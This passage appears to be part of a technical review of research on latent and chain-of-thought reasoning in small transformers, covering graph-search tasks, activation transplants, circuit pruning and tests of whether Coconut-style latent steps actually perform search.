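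Cheng and Zhang could separate the effect of depth from that of graph type by using the new procedure to generate graphs with H from 3 to 6 and testing the existing models on them without retraining. If the direct and pause-token models failed on these graphs too, the longer routes would not be the main cause. If they succeeded at six hops and failed at seven, depth would be a much better explanation.

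### Why the chain-of-thought model may have come last

The shortcut that Cheng and Zhang found in the chain-of-thought model doesn't easily explain its poor result on long routes. In their test graphs, that shortcut usually favours the right first step. The next node on the correct route always has one arrow in and at least one arrow out, so its in-degree minus out-degree is never above zero. The alternatives are extra nodes, whose average in-degree is

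1 + 6/(13 − H)

This is 2 at seven hops and 7 at 12 hops. At 12 hops, the extra nodes also have almost no arrows leading out. If a model tended to choose nodes with a low in-degree minus out-degree, the first step should therefore get easier for it as the routes get longer.

Wrong turns also become shallower as the problems get longer. No arrow leads from an extra node back to the main lines, so a wrong turn can pass through at most 12 nodes in a seven-hop problem and at most two in a 12-hop problem. The chain-of-thought model had no examples of backing out of a wrong turn, so taking one could ruin the proof. On the longest problems, though, looking one or two steps ahead would be enough to avoid the dead ends.

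Proof length is a more likely explanation. The model was trained on proofs of at most six sentences, but then had to write proofs of seven to 12. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), a model trained on sequences of four letters still produced only four when given a sequence of five. Cheng and Zhang's model may likewise have stopped near the lengths it was trained on.

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found a similar result in much larger models. They fine-tuned pretrained models to decide whether statements in propositional logic were true, either directly or after writing a proof. They then tested the models on statements that needed longer proofs than any in training. Writing proofs generally helped when the problems were varied and the proofs fairly short. On the deepest problems, direct answers were better by up to 50 percentage points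 in a seven-billion-parameter model.

The proof-writing models made fewer ordinary errors, but failing to finish became a serious problem. Some of the training proofs included backtracking, so showing a model how to leave a dead end may not be enough for it to handle longer proofs. Tong and colleagues caution that their models, which learned from supplied proofs, may not represent models that develop their own written reasoning through reinforcement learning.

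When there are only two possible answers, a direct model that guesses gets about half the problems right, while a chain-of-thought model that never finishes its proof gets none. If Cheng and Zhang counted unfinished proofs as errors, their chain-of-thought model could have come last even if it followed the arrows better than the direct model did.

Small errors at each step would also add up, but probably not by enough. If a model wrote each sentence correctly 98% of the time, it would complete 89% of six-hop proofs and 78% of 12-hop proofs. Scoring the generated proofs sentence by sentence would show whether the model chose the wrong branch, stopped early, or reached the right node and then gave the wrong answer. Only choosing the wrong branch would point to a different way of searching.

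### How much depends on the reasoning style

Cheng and Zhang argue that their design isolates the effect of the "thinking interface", their term for the reasoning style. Their argument is most convincing when comparing the pause-token and full-latent models. Both have six extra positions, are trained only on questions and answers, and have access to the question when they answer. The main difference is that the pause-token model receives a fixed vector at each extra position, while the full-latent model receives its own previous output. Both were tested on the same problems, so the change in graph type can't explain why one did better than the other.

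Feeding its output back lets the full-latent model compute through more layers in sequence. Information can pass through its four layers seven times: once to produce the first latent vector, five times for the others and once to answer. That gives it 28 layers of sequential computation, compared with four for the pause-token and direct models. A direct model with 28 layers would help show whether the latent models benefit from reusing the same layers or from having more layers in sequence. Cheng and Zhang note that they left out looped transformers, which would be another useful comparison.

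The comparison with chain of thought is less controlled, because the chain-of-thought model also had different supervision and had to produce much longer outputs at test time, while the latent models always took six steps. A fairer comparison would train a chain-of-thought model on searches with dead ends and test it on long problems that don't require more sentences than it saw in training.

The results also don't show that a direct-answer model has to rely on shortcuts. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes six-layer models that learned to name the next node on the way to a goal without writing anything first. The researchers generated 883 million examples and balanced the training graphs so that simple heuristics wouldn't help. The model was almost perfect on several kinds of graph. Its internal activity suggested that it stored a set of reachable nodes for each node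 and merged these sets from layer to layer. Unlike Cheng and Zhang's models, it could attend to later positions in the prompt as well as earlier ones.

When that model's training required looking up to 12 steps ahead, it could handle 13 and 14 steps but no more. A model can learn a real search and still fail on longer problems, so failure at 7 to 12 hops doesn't prove that a model was using shortcuts. The paper also tested versions that wrote out intermediate steps, including a depth-first search. These were easier to train but still had trouble with larger graphs.

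Training all five styles on balanced graphs would show how much of the difference depends on the available cues. If the direct and pause-token models then learned to search, the original result would mean that latent models are less likely to rely on a shortcut, which is a weaker claim than saying each style leads to its own algorithm. Repeating the similarity analysis across several seeds per style would show whether the differences between styles exceed the usual variation between seeds.

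Cheng and Zhang acknowledge that their models are small and their task is artificial, and they leave open whether the findings apply to large pretrained models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe had noted that the evidence for parallel search in latent models trained from scratch was unclear for models with more than two layers. Cheng and Zhang extend that evidence to four layers, but their similarity grids can't show whether the latent models use the frontier to reach an answer. To test this, they had to swap latent vectors between runs and trace the components that update those vectors.

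## The search circuit inside the latent model

### Swapping two arrows and moving one vector

The first of these interventions changes the graph at a chosen depth. It needs two chains of equal length, as in this small example:

Tom → terpus → brimpus → lempus

Sam → dumpus → wumpus → scrompus

If the question is whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus, the right answer is "lempus". To alter the graph at depth 2, Cheng and Zhang would swap the targets of the second arrows, so that every terpus is a wumpus and every dumpus is a brimpus. Tom's route then leads to "scrompus". The names, the order of the facts and the number of arrows into and out of each node all stay the same, so a model that relied on degree cues should give the same answer as before.

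They run the model on both versions and save the latent vectors. They then rerun the model on the original version, replace the vector at one step with its counterpart from the altered version, and let the model compute the remaining latent vectors and the answer. The cached question and the earlier steps still come from the original. They record how often the replacement changes the answer to the one correct for the altered graph.

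Suppose a model follows one arrow per step. After a swap at depth 2, its first latent vector represents "terpus" in both versions, so transplanting that vector changes nothing. Its second vector represents "brimpus" in the original and "wumpus" in the altered version. If the altered second vector is transplanted into the original run, the model continues from "wumpus" through the original graph and arrives at "scrompus". The predictions for all swap depths and latent vectors form a triangle.

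| Arrows swapped | Vector 1 transplanted | Vector 2 transplanted | Vector 3 transplanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer flips | Answer flips | Answer flips |
| Second | No change | Answer flips | Answer flips |
| Third | No change | No change | Answer flips |

If a model had worked out the answer before its first latent step, transplanting the first vector could flip the answer regardless of the depth of the swap. If the model did not use its latent vectors, transplanting them would have no effect.

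On eight-hop problems, the bottleneck-latent model showed a clear triangle, the full-latent model showed a weaker one, and the pause-token model showed none. Cheng and Zhang conclude that only the bottleneck-latent model strongly adopted a recurrent algorithm. For that model, the transplants are much better evidence than the earlier correlations, because they show that the vectors affect the answer and that the effect depends on depth as expected if the model is searching. The results for the other two models are harder to interpret.

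The pause-token result may follow from the model's design. Its input at each thinking position is the same learned vector in both versions, so transplanting that vector can't change anything. Transplanting its final-layer vectors would also have little effect, because later positions attend to keys and values that each layer computes from its input, and the last layer's output doesn't reach them. Cheng and Zhang don't specify which vectors they moved. A more informative control would transplant all the keys and values cached at a pause position.

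The full-latent model can still attend to the original question while it answers, so it may be able to undo a transplant. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that some looped transformers do this. The researchers trained the models on lists of reorderings to give the combined effect of all the reorderings up to each point. The models worked through each list from left to right at a steady rate. The researchers then copied the finished part of one run into a run on a different list. One model kept 97% to 100% of the transplanted results. Another kept 2% and returned to the correct results for its own list at 99% of positions. Both models computed step by step, so a weak transplant effect doesn't rule out a step-by-step algorithm in the full-latent model.

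### A loop that covers more than one arrow per step

The bottleneck-latent model was the most accurate on problems with 7 to 12 hops, even though six latent steps can't follow routes that long at one arrow per step. Cheng and Zhang suggest that it runs a "soft" loop, in which a single step can cover more than one arrow. In a "hard" loop, every step covers exactly one. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model with a built-in limit of one arrow per step. A mask lets information travel only between neighbouring nodes, so it can move at most k arrows in k steps.

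To test the idea, Cheng and Zhang gave the trained models five, six or seven thinking steps on the longer problems. The bottleneck-latent model's accuracy barely changed. The full-latent model was sensitive to having one step fewer, and the pause-token model was sensitive to having one more.

This fits a soft loop but doesn't establish one. A model that always finished its search by the fourth step would also still work without the sixth, and a model might fail with seven steps only because it never had a seventh in training. Accuracy at each route length would be more informative. For example, if every step covered two arrows, five steps should be enough for 10 hops but not for 11 or 12.

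Looped transformers can also move along a chain at uneven speeds. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained looped transformers to follow a chain of eight arrows and supervised only the final answer. In a model with eight loops, some walks advanced mainly one node per loop and others mainly two, and both kinds stayed at the target after reaching it. A model with six loops advanced at irregular speeds.

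Zhang and colleagues found that speed depends on the number of loops available in training. Models with one loop per list item learned to solve one position per loop, and models with half as many loops learned to solve two. By that rule, a latent model trained with six steps for at most six hops should have learned to follow about one arrow per step, which is too slow for 12-hop problems. The rule has exceptions, since models that computed parity never went slower than about 1 to 1.5 positions per loop, however many loops they had. Still, it is unclear where the latent model's extra speed comes from.

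One possible source is the first pass over the question, when the model puts all the facts through its four layers before producing a latent vector. According to *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, the sets of reachable nodes that a transformer merges can double in size at every layer. If something similar happens here, the vector at a single fact may already encode a route several arrows long, and a latent step that uses it could advance several arrows at once.

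### Pruning the updates

Cheng and Zhang pruned the bottleneck-latent model to find the components behind the search. The model has 20 components, with four attention heads and an MLP in each of its four layers. Their method removes whole components, unlike ACDC, the circuit search described earlier, which removes single edges.

To prune a component, Cheng and Zhang replaced its output with its average over 512 eight-hop graphs and their altered versions. This removes the component's information about the particular problem. They used a separate average for each of the five updates between successive latent vectors.

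Two scores measure how well the pruned model reproduces the full one. Agreement, C, is the share of problems on which both favour the same candidate. The second score uses the margin, which is the difference between the model's scores for the two candidates:

R² = 1 − Σ(pruned margin − full margin)² / Σ(full margin − average full margin)²

An R² of 1 means that the pruned model reproduces every margin exactly. The procedure is as follows:

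1. Start with all 20 components.
2. Try removing each remaining component in turn, and calculate C and R².
3. Rule out any removal that leaves C below 0.90 or R² below 0.80.
4. Of the removals still allowed, make the one with the lowest cost.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no removal is allowed.

cost = ½ × [(1 − C)/0.10 + (1 − R²)/0.20]

For example, a removal that left C at 0.97 and R² at 0.95 would have a penalty of 0.275, and one that left C at 0.99 and R² at 0.85 would have a penalty of 0.425. The procedure would make the first removal, even though the second preserves more of the model's choices.

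Pruning left eight components, with 91.9% agreement and an R² of 0.837. Cheng and Zhang then tested the circuit on 7- to 12-hop problems that they hadn't used for pruning.

| Components left active during the updates | Agreement with the full model (%) |
|---|---|
| The selected eight | 90.9 |
| The other twelve | 52.7 |
| A random eight | 55.8 |

Guessing at random between two candidates would match the model half the time, so the other twelve components preserve almost no information about its choices. Cheng and Zhang explain the roles of four of the selected components, all in layer 4. The random sets are an easier comparison to beat because only about one in 69 would contain all four. Cheng and Zhang report only one pruned circuit, so the variation between searches is unknown.

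To check that the circuit preserved the search as well as the answers, Cheng and Zhang repeated the transplants on it. They used new eight-hop problems with the swap at depth 4 and measured how much more often the model gave the altered graph's answer. The peak increase was 69.9% in the full model and 63.9% in the circuit, and the effect rose and fell similarly in both over the six steps. Random sets of eight showed little effect. The circuit's results were stable from 7 to 12 hops.

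This is good evidence that the eight components perform most of the search from one latent vector to the next. But they are not the whole algorithm. The pruning left all 20 components active while the model processed the question and while it turned the six latent vectors into an answer.

### One update, component by component

Suppose the current latent vector represents "terpus" and the model has to find "brimpus". Cheng and Zhang explain four components of layer 4, namely the MLP and the first, second and fourth attention heads.

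An attention head works like a lookup. The current position supplies a query, and every earlier position supplies a key and a value. The head compares the query with the keys and returns a mixture of the values, weighted towards the best matches.

Head 1 looks up facts by their left side. Its query for "terpus" matches the key for "terpus is brimpus", and the value it returns contains "brimpus". If the latent vector represented several nodes, the same head could look up facts about all of them at once. To test the head's role, Cheng and Zhang changed one side of a fact and then inserted only the keys, or only the values, from the altered question's cache. Changes to the left side affected the answer mainly through the keys, and changes to the right side mainly through the values.

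This supports the claim that the model searches forward. A head that searched backward would match "brimpus" on the right side of "terpus is brimpus" and return "terpus". In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) describe a model that searches backward. They trained it to find paths through trees, and its "deduction heads" climb from the goal towards the root, one level per layer, in a single pass.

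Wu and colleagues found a similar division between keys and values in looped transformers. In one experiment, the first run had to go from C to D and the second from A to B, but the second run's graph also had an arrow from C to E. When they copied only the first run's attention pattern into the second, the second run answered E in 77.8% of cases, because it looked up C in its own graph. When they copied the attention head's full output instead, it answered D in 80.9% of cases.

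The two kinds of recurrent model look up arrows in much the same way. This similarity alone doesn't show that they run the same algorithm, because attention always selects by key and returns values, and almost any method of following arrows would use it this way.

The MLP then helps turn what head 1 retrieved into the next latent vector. Cheng and Zhang examined the update from the second vector to the third. In terms of the small graph, they gave the model the output that head 1 would have produced if the search had started from Sam. The next query and the final answer shifted strongly towards Sam's chain when the MLP could respond to this output, but much less when its response was frozen. Changing the MLP's response alone had almost no effect.

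The retrieved information therefore takes two routes, one through the MLP and one directly along the residual stream. Cheng and Zhang describe the MLP as a filter that selects information for the next step. The experiment shows that the MLP strengthens the signal from head 1, but a filter should also suppress something, and they don't identify what it would suppress.

The circuit closely resembles the two-layer network that Zhu and colleagues built by hand, which uses the same kind of lookup followed by an MLP filter. The two-layer Coconut model they trained also attended mostly to facts about nodes it had already reached. At the first step, these facts received an average attention score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other facts. By the fourth step, the averages were 0.29 and 0.12. These scores describe only where the model attended, but Cheng and Zhang's interventions show that the lookups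 change the answer.

While the search is under way, heads 1, 2 and 4 also compare the current state with the two candidates. They read the positions where the question names "lempus" and "scrompus", whose vectors already contain information about each candidate's place in the graph. Cheng and Zhang tested this comparison by making two changes, first separately and then together:

| Query comes from a search starting at | Candidate keys come from | Evidence for "lempus" |
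|---|---|---|
| Tom | The original graph | Strong |
| Sam | The original graph | Weaker |
| Tom | A graph with "lempus" and "scrompus" exchanged | Weaker |
| Sam | A graph with "lempus" and "scrompus" exchanged | Restored |

In the last row, "lempus" is at the end of Sam's chain, so Sam's query matches it. The evidence for a candidate therefore depends on whether its position in the graph fits the current state of the search.

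Head 1 had the largest effect on this matching. Head 2 mattered more for the information returned from the candidates' positions and for the final answer. The final-answer result comes from only 43 of 96 graph pairs, because Cheng and Zhang excluded pairs for which the model initially got either answer wrong.

The matching suggests another explanation for the model's speed. The candidates come after the facts in the question, so their vectors can gather information about the nodes that lead to them. If the vector for "lempus" already included "brimpus", the search from Tom would only need to reach "brimpus". The model would then be searching from both ends, and would finish the backward part before the first latent step.

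Cheng and Zhang's test for backward search would not have detected this, because it covered the final position of the question and the thinking positions but not the candidates' own positions. They also didn't measure how far back the candidates' vectors reach. Probes could test whether the vector for "lempus" contains "brimpus", "terpus" or "Tom".

### One circuit for five models

Cheng and Zhang looked for a circuit only in the bottleneck-latent model. They conclude that both latent models have a recurrent search circuit, but their only evidence for the full-latent model is its accuracy, its correlations with the frontier and a weaker transplant pattern. This matters because the full-latent and pause-token models are the best-controlled pair in the study, and no circuit has been identified in either.

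The bottleneck-latent model must answer from its six latent vectors alone, so training strongly favors putting a complete search into them. The circuit may therefore result as much from the bottleneck as from the latent steps. Pruning the full-latent model in the same way would help separate the two effects.

The claim that different reasoning styles lead to distinct mechanisms rests on different kinds of evidence for different models. Cheng and Zhang intervened on individual components of the bottleneck-latent model, but for the direct, chain-of-thought and pause-token models they report only accuracies, errors on altered graphs and weak correlations with a forward search. They didn't extract circuits from those three models or transfer a circuit from one model to another. Brinkmann and colleagues and *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* both recovered search algorithms from models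 without latent steps, so circuit analysis is possible without them.

The chain-of-thought model might share part of the circuit. After writing "Tom is a terpus", it has to find the fact that begins with "terpus" and write its right side, which is the same lookup that head 1 performs. The experiment that separated keys from values in the latent model could test whether a head in the chain-of-thought model also stores left sides in its keys and right sides in its values. If so, the two models would follow arrows in the same way, though they could still differ in how many nodes they follow at once and how they choose the first step.

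The circuit results also need repeating with other random seeds. The error bars in Cheng and Zhang's circuit experiments come from resampling the graphs, so they measure variation between problems but not between trained models. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, only 8 of 22 looped models trained from scratch with the same architecture and number of loops learned the algorithm.

Supervision could explain some of the difference between the chain-of-thought and latent models. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of looped models with the same starting weights, inputs and architecture. One model in each pair received feedback only on its final answer, and the other received feedback after every loop. They then froze the models and trained a small linear map to adjust the vectors before one extra loop, aiming to make that loop advance one or two arrows.

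| Feedback during training | Success at advancing one arrow (%) | Success at advancing two arrows (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 66.5 | 50.5 |
| Every loop | 100 | 13.2 |

Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the linear map can only select operations the model has already learned. If so, supervision alone changed what the models learned, even though their reasoning style was the same. The different training signals in Cheng and Zhang's study could likewise have led to different algorithms.

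Cheng and Zhang leave open whether a looped transformer would learn the same forward search. Existing work on looped models can't settle this, because Wu and colleagues used graphs in which each node had only one outgoing edge, so there were no branches to choose between, and Zhang and colleagues used lists. Training a looped model on ProsQA-Ext would expose it to the same branches and shortcuts as the other five models, and would show whether reusing layers is enough to produce the search without extra positions.

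## Pretrained models compared with matched controls on graph tasks

Cheng and Zhang found their search circuit in a small model trained from random weights. Hao and colleagues had earlier made a similar claim about a pretrained model, GPT-2, which they fine-tuned with Coconut on ProsQA. They argued that its latent steps perform a breadth-first search, tracking several routes at once and gradually giving more weight to those that reach the answer.

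For evidence, Hao and colleagues interrupted the model after k latent steps, switched it back to text, supplied the word "Every", and measured the probability it gave each category as the continuation. If the model is searching on Tom's puzzle, it should favour "terpus" and "dumpus" after one latent step. After two, it should favour "brimpus" and other categories two arrows from Tom. In the individual puzzles they presented, the model seemed to spread its probability over several categories at first and concentrate it later.

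Zhu and colleagues' superposition theorem shows that a latent vector can hold such a set of categories. Three studies from 2026 tested whether fine-tuned models rely on one.

### Taking the latent steps away

If Coconut searches one level per latent step, it should do much worse when it must answer immediately after the question. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* describes this test on models fine-tuned for ProsQA, as do Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, who also used SmolLM2, a family of small open language models.

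| Source | Model | Accuracy with latent steps (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | GPT-2, Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | GPT-2, CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | Llama 1B, Coconut | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | GPT-2, Coconut | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2 135M, Coconut | 93.3 | 92.3 |
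| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2 360M, Coconut | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | SmolLM2 1.7B, Coconut | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The largest drop is one percentage point. Dilgren and Wiegreffe reached the same conclusion by inserting the token that ends the latent phase early, after zero to five steps. They recorded how many steps a model needed to reach the answer it gives after all six. On ProsQA and PrOntoQA, a similar logic dataset with fewer misleading paths, Coconut and CODI models rarely needed any latent steps. Chain-of-thought models needed between 47% and 98% of their written reasoning.

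The two kinds of model seem to solve ProsQA differently, but not in the way Hao and colleagues proposed. The chain-of-thought model needs the text it generates to reach its answer, while the Coconut model can usually find the answer from the question alone, so it resembles a direct-answer model.

Similar averages can hide changes in individual answers. In the GPT-2 Coconut model from *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, removing the latent steps changed only one of 500 answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' model solved 17 of 500 test puzzles with its latent steps but not without them. On those 17, the model did not clearly favor the answer after reading the question, so the latent steps may help when the first attempt is inconclusive.

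A model might also use its latent steps when it has them and fall back on another route when it doesn't. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports a test of this with activation patching. The researchers copied activations from one puzzle into a run on a partner puzzle with a different answer, and scored each patch by how far it restored the original output:

recovery = 1 − KL(original ‖ patched) / KL(original ‖ partner)

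A score of 1 means complete recovery. Copying the activations at the question's positions restored much of the original output, while copying those at all latent positions restored almost none. The partner puzzle was still available in the model's cache, which may have overridden the copied activations, as happens in some looped models. In either case, the question influenced the answer far more than the latent steps did.

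The study identified the directions in each latent vector to which the model's output was most sensitive. Removing them left accuracy almost unchanged. But in the Llama version of Coconut, multiplying the component along a single direction by ten flipped 93% of the answers, while doing the same along a random direction flipped none. Such a large change may push the vector well outside its normal range. The result shows that the latent steps can affect the answer, but not that the model uses them to search.

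The GPT-2 Coconut model's latent vectors also hardly change after the first step. Using each vector as the prediction for the next gave an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect prediction. A search that moves from "terpus" to "brimpus" to "lempus" should produce larger changes, unless only a very small part of the vector represents the search.

### The search pattern without recurrence

A matched control is a model trained like the one under study except for a single feature. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* introduces two such controls for Coconut. The first, pause-as-thought, is trained with the same staged removal of written steps but has pause tokens in place of latent steps. If the search pattern depends on feeding the output back, this model shouldn't show the pattern.

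The second control keeps the feedback but disrupts the curriculum. At each training step, the model has a 30% chance of training on a stage other than the current one. This tests whether the pattern depends on removing the written steps in order.

The pause control closely, but not perfectly, matches Coconut. On GPT-2, the control trained with batches of 128 puzzles and Coconut with batches of 256, so the control received about twice as many updates over the same number of passes through the data. On Llama, both used the same batch size.

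The researchers repeated Hao and colleagues' test on hundreds of puzzles. They compared only categories whose distance from the start matched the number of latent steps, so after two steps they compared the categories two arrows away. The table shows how often the category the GPT-2 models ranked highest among these led to the right answer.

| Latent steps taken and depth examined | Coconut (%) | Pause control (%) | Disturbed curriculum (%) |
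|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 90.7 |
| 2 | 63.2 | 71.6 | 89.1 |
| 3 | 85.2 | 88.6 | 86.6 |
| 4 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 70.9 |

Coconut and the pause control both concentrate their probability on fewer categories as depth increases, and the Llama models gave a similar result. By contrast, the model with the disturbed curriculum starts high and gets worse, although it has the same feedback as Coconut. The pattern is therefore not evidence that recurrence produces a search.

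The test may explain why a model without recurrence shows the pattern. Suppose a model works out "lempus" while reading Tom's puzzle, and its latent vectors hold that answer from then on. "Lempus" is three arrows from Tom, so the test doesn't examine it after one or two steps, and the model looks undecided. After three steps the test includes "lempus", and the model looks confident. A fixed answer would then look like a search that gradually narrows. ProsQA's shortest routes have three to six arrows, and in the table both models improve most at depth 3, where the answer can first appear.

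The total probabilities also fit this explanation. After one latent step, Coconut and the pause control gave almost no probability to any category one arrow from the start. A model that held those categories in superposition should have given them much more.

However, the low probabilities could also come from a lack of recent training in writing out solutions. By the end of training, neither model writes any of the solution, so both may have lost the ability to continue after "Every". The disturbed curriculum keeps returning its model to stages with written sentences. After one latent step, that model gave 97% of its probability to the neighbouring categories and 85% to those that led to the answer. The test may therefore partly measure how well a model can still write the next sentence.

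In a probe, a model can appear to choose good steps even if it has never solved a puzzle. The original GPT-2 had no training on these puzzles, yet before any thinking steps, the neighbouring category it rated most probable led to the answer 81.3% of the time, although it gave all of the neighbouring categories very little probability. One likely reason is the degree cue that Cheng and Zhang found in ProsQA. Names with more outgoing arrows appear in more of the facts, and language models tend to give higher probability to words that appeared recently in the text.

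Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used a test that avoids the changing depth. At every thinking position, they applied the logit lens to the final-layer vector and compared the scores of all the names in the graph, grouped as the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer and everything else. In the fine-tuned GPT-2 Coconut model, the final answer scored highest at every thinking position. They conclude that the model finds the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through the latent steps.

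The chain-of-thought model favoured the correct next node at the early steps and the final answer only at the end. This is weak evidence about when the model computes the answer, because the researchers supplied the correct written solution and read the model's prediction for the next name. A model trained to write "Tom is a terpus" should favour "terpus" there, even if it has already computed the final answer, "lempus", elsewhere in its activations.

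Rizvi-Martel and colleagues call the Coconut model's method a shortcut because it bypasses the latent steps. The model could still search the graph across its 12 layers as it processes the question, rather than rely on superficial cues. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also raise this possibility. These tests don't show how the model finds its answer during that pass.

### Three ways of answering with the same weights

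If the latent steps contribute so little, something else must explain Coconut's advantage over direct answering. To find it, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer directly, write out their reasoning or use latent steps. The three modes shared the same weights and training data, so any difference in accuracy had to come from what the model did after reading the question.

The table compares these models with ordinary ones trained separately for each style. It shows how many percentage points latent reasoning gained over direct answering on ProsQA.

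| Latent method and base model | Trained separately | Same weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Coconut, Llama 1B | 9.8 | 0.0 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 11.2 | −0.4 |

The advantage almost disappears, which fits Hao and colleagues' own results with staged training. Training on the solutions seems to teach the model a better way to process the question that it can use without any thinking steps.

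More surprisingly, the written mode was less accurate than latent reasoning in the GPT-2 models, by 6.0 points in the Coconut version and 7.4 points in the CODI version. The direct mode matched the latent one, so the same weights answered more questions correctly in one pass than when writing out the steps. If the model had used writing only to report an answer it had already found, the direct and written modes should have been about equally accurate.

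This suggests that one network can use different procedures depending on how it answers. The written mode may choose its first step from the local connections and then follow the arrows, as Cheng and Zhang's chain-of-thought model partly did. Or it might choose the right route and then make ordinary errors in writing it out. Comparing the two modes' mistakes would help distinguish these explanations.

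Models like these would also be well suited to comparing circuits, because a researcher could find the circuit for the direct mode and test it in the written mode without matching up attention heads. Dilgren and Wiegreffe compared only the modes' accuracy. Training three modes together may also lead them to share more computation than separate models would.

### Blending words in a large reasoning model

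Soft Thinking, a method that Zhen Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs no extra training. Instead of one token's embedding, the model's next input is a weighted average of the embeddings of several likely tokens:

input = p1·e1 + p2·e2 + … + pk·ek

Here each e is a token's embedding and each p is that token's share of the probability. If a model gave "terpus" 60% and "dumpus" 40%, its next input would contain both names in those proportions. The weights are identical, so any difference from written reasoning comes from the input.

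Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32.5 billion parameters. Every 50 steps, they ran the model once with the blended input and once with the embedding of the most likely token alone, leaving the earlier inputs unchanged. The resulting hidden vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The logit lens also gave nearly identical predictions for the two inputs in the middle layers.

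The close match isn't surprising, because one token usually had nearly all the probability, so blending in the alternatives hardly changed the model's input. The blends had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about the same as a blend of 95% one token and 5% another.

To address this, the researchers also gave equal weight to the 3, 10 or 15 most likely tokens. The internal predictions still moved close to those for the single most likely token by the middle layers, which is better evidence that the model discards most of the blend. But with three equally weighted tokens, accuracy on one set of 500 problems fell from about 97% to 94%, and the average reasoning length rose from about 4,300 to 5,400 tokens. Small differences at each step can evidently add up over thousands of steps.

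For ordinary Soft Thinking, blended and written reasoning appear to involve almost the same computation. This is a much narrower convergence than a match between Coconut and chain of thought would be, because Soft Thinking uses a pretrained model whose next input is usually close to an ordinary word, and the model has not been trained to use the difference.

### Moving features between two prompts

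In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tried a more direct comparison, again on mathematics. They used sparse autoencoders, which express a model's activation vector as a combination of a few features from a long list. They took features from a run with chain-of-thought prompting, inserted them into a run without it, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. The inserted features usually raised this log-probability in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but in a 70-million-parameter model they had no reliable benefit and often lowered it.

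In the larger model, features from one condition helped the other, but the experiment's design doesn't support the conclusion that the two kinds of reasoning share a mechanism. The model didn't write any reasoning before the researchers took its activations. The "chain-of-thought" condition was a prompt with three worked examples before the question, and the other condition was the question alone. The prompts therefore differed in length, format and number of problems, and any of these differences could have changed the features.

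The researchers also intervened only at the last token of the prompt and only in the second layer. The 2.8-billion-parameter model has 32 layers, so the second layer is too early to capture most of the computation on a multi-step problem.

The way Chen and colleagues identified features is another problem. They trained a separate autoencoder for each condition, so the twentieth feature in one list need not mean the same thing as the twentieth in the other, and they don't explain how they matched the two lists. In the larger model, inserting features chosen at random often helped more than inserting those that differed most between the conditions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that useful information is widely distributed. It could equally mean that the inserted values changed the vector in some general way that made the right answer more likely, without transferring any particular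 step of reasoning.

### Models that do need their latent steps

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained small Coconut models from random weights and got the opposite result on ProsQA. A four-layer model answered 96.2% of questions correctly with its latent steps and 16.0% without them. At intermediate steps, two-layer models assigned most of their probability to the correct next node but kept a substantial share on its wrong neighbours, as expected from a search in superposition.

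The four-layer result appears to come from one run. When the researchers trained three models at each depth, the results varied widely.

| Layers | Accuracy with latent steps (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0 ± 0.9 | 30.9 ± 8.4 |
| 4 | 96.9 ± 1.2 | 33.2 ± 25.0 |
| 8 | 83.4 ± 2.5 | 67.9 ± 5.5 |
| 12 | 71.7 ± 8.8 | 54.4 ± 23.4 |

One of the four-layer models still scored 61.8% without its latent steps. At 8 and 12 layers, removing them lowered scores by an average of only 15 to 17 points. The paper's main text argues that deeper models continue to depend on their latent steps. The repeated runs better support the explanation in its appendix, which is that the gap shrinks because deeper models can find the answer without those steps.

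The very low scores need another explanation. A score of 16% is far below what guessing between the two candidates would give, which suggests that the model often named something else. Its training may explain this. This version of Coconut learns to name the first node on the route after one latent step, the second after two, and so on, so it may use the number of steps to determine how far along the route to go. Removing the steps could therefore change which node the model tries to name, as well as reduce the computation available to it.

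The test on fine-tuned models was easier to pass. It compared only the probabilities of the two candidates, so the model couldn't fail by naming a node halfway along the route. Scoring the small models the same way would show how much of the drop comes from losing the search itself.

### Why training from scratch might make a difference

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that pretraining discourages superposition because training a language model to predict one next token rewards it for committing to a single token in its last layers. They gave a one-billion-parameter Pythia model equal blends of randomly chosen tokens and measured how uncertain its predictions were at each layer. The uncertainty fell sharply in the last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights. Across versions of Pythia saved during pretraining, this drop developed gradually.

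This is good evidence that pretraining makes it harder to represent several words at once. It doesn't explain how fine-tuned models can answer without any latent steps. Pretraining might help them do this, because GPT-2 has already learned to look up earlier mentions of a word and use what followed them. Fine-tuning may turn those lookups into a search during the first pass more easily than it can teach the model a new procedure for its latent steps.

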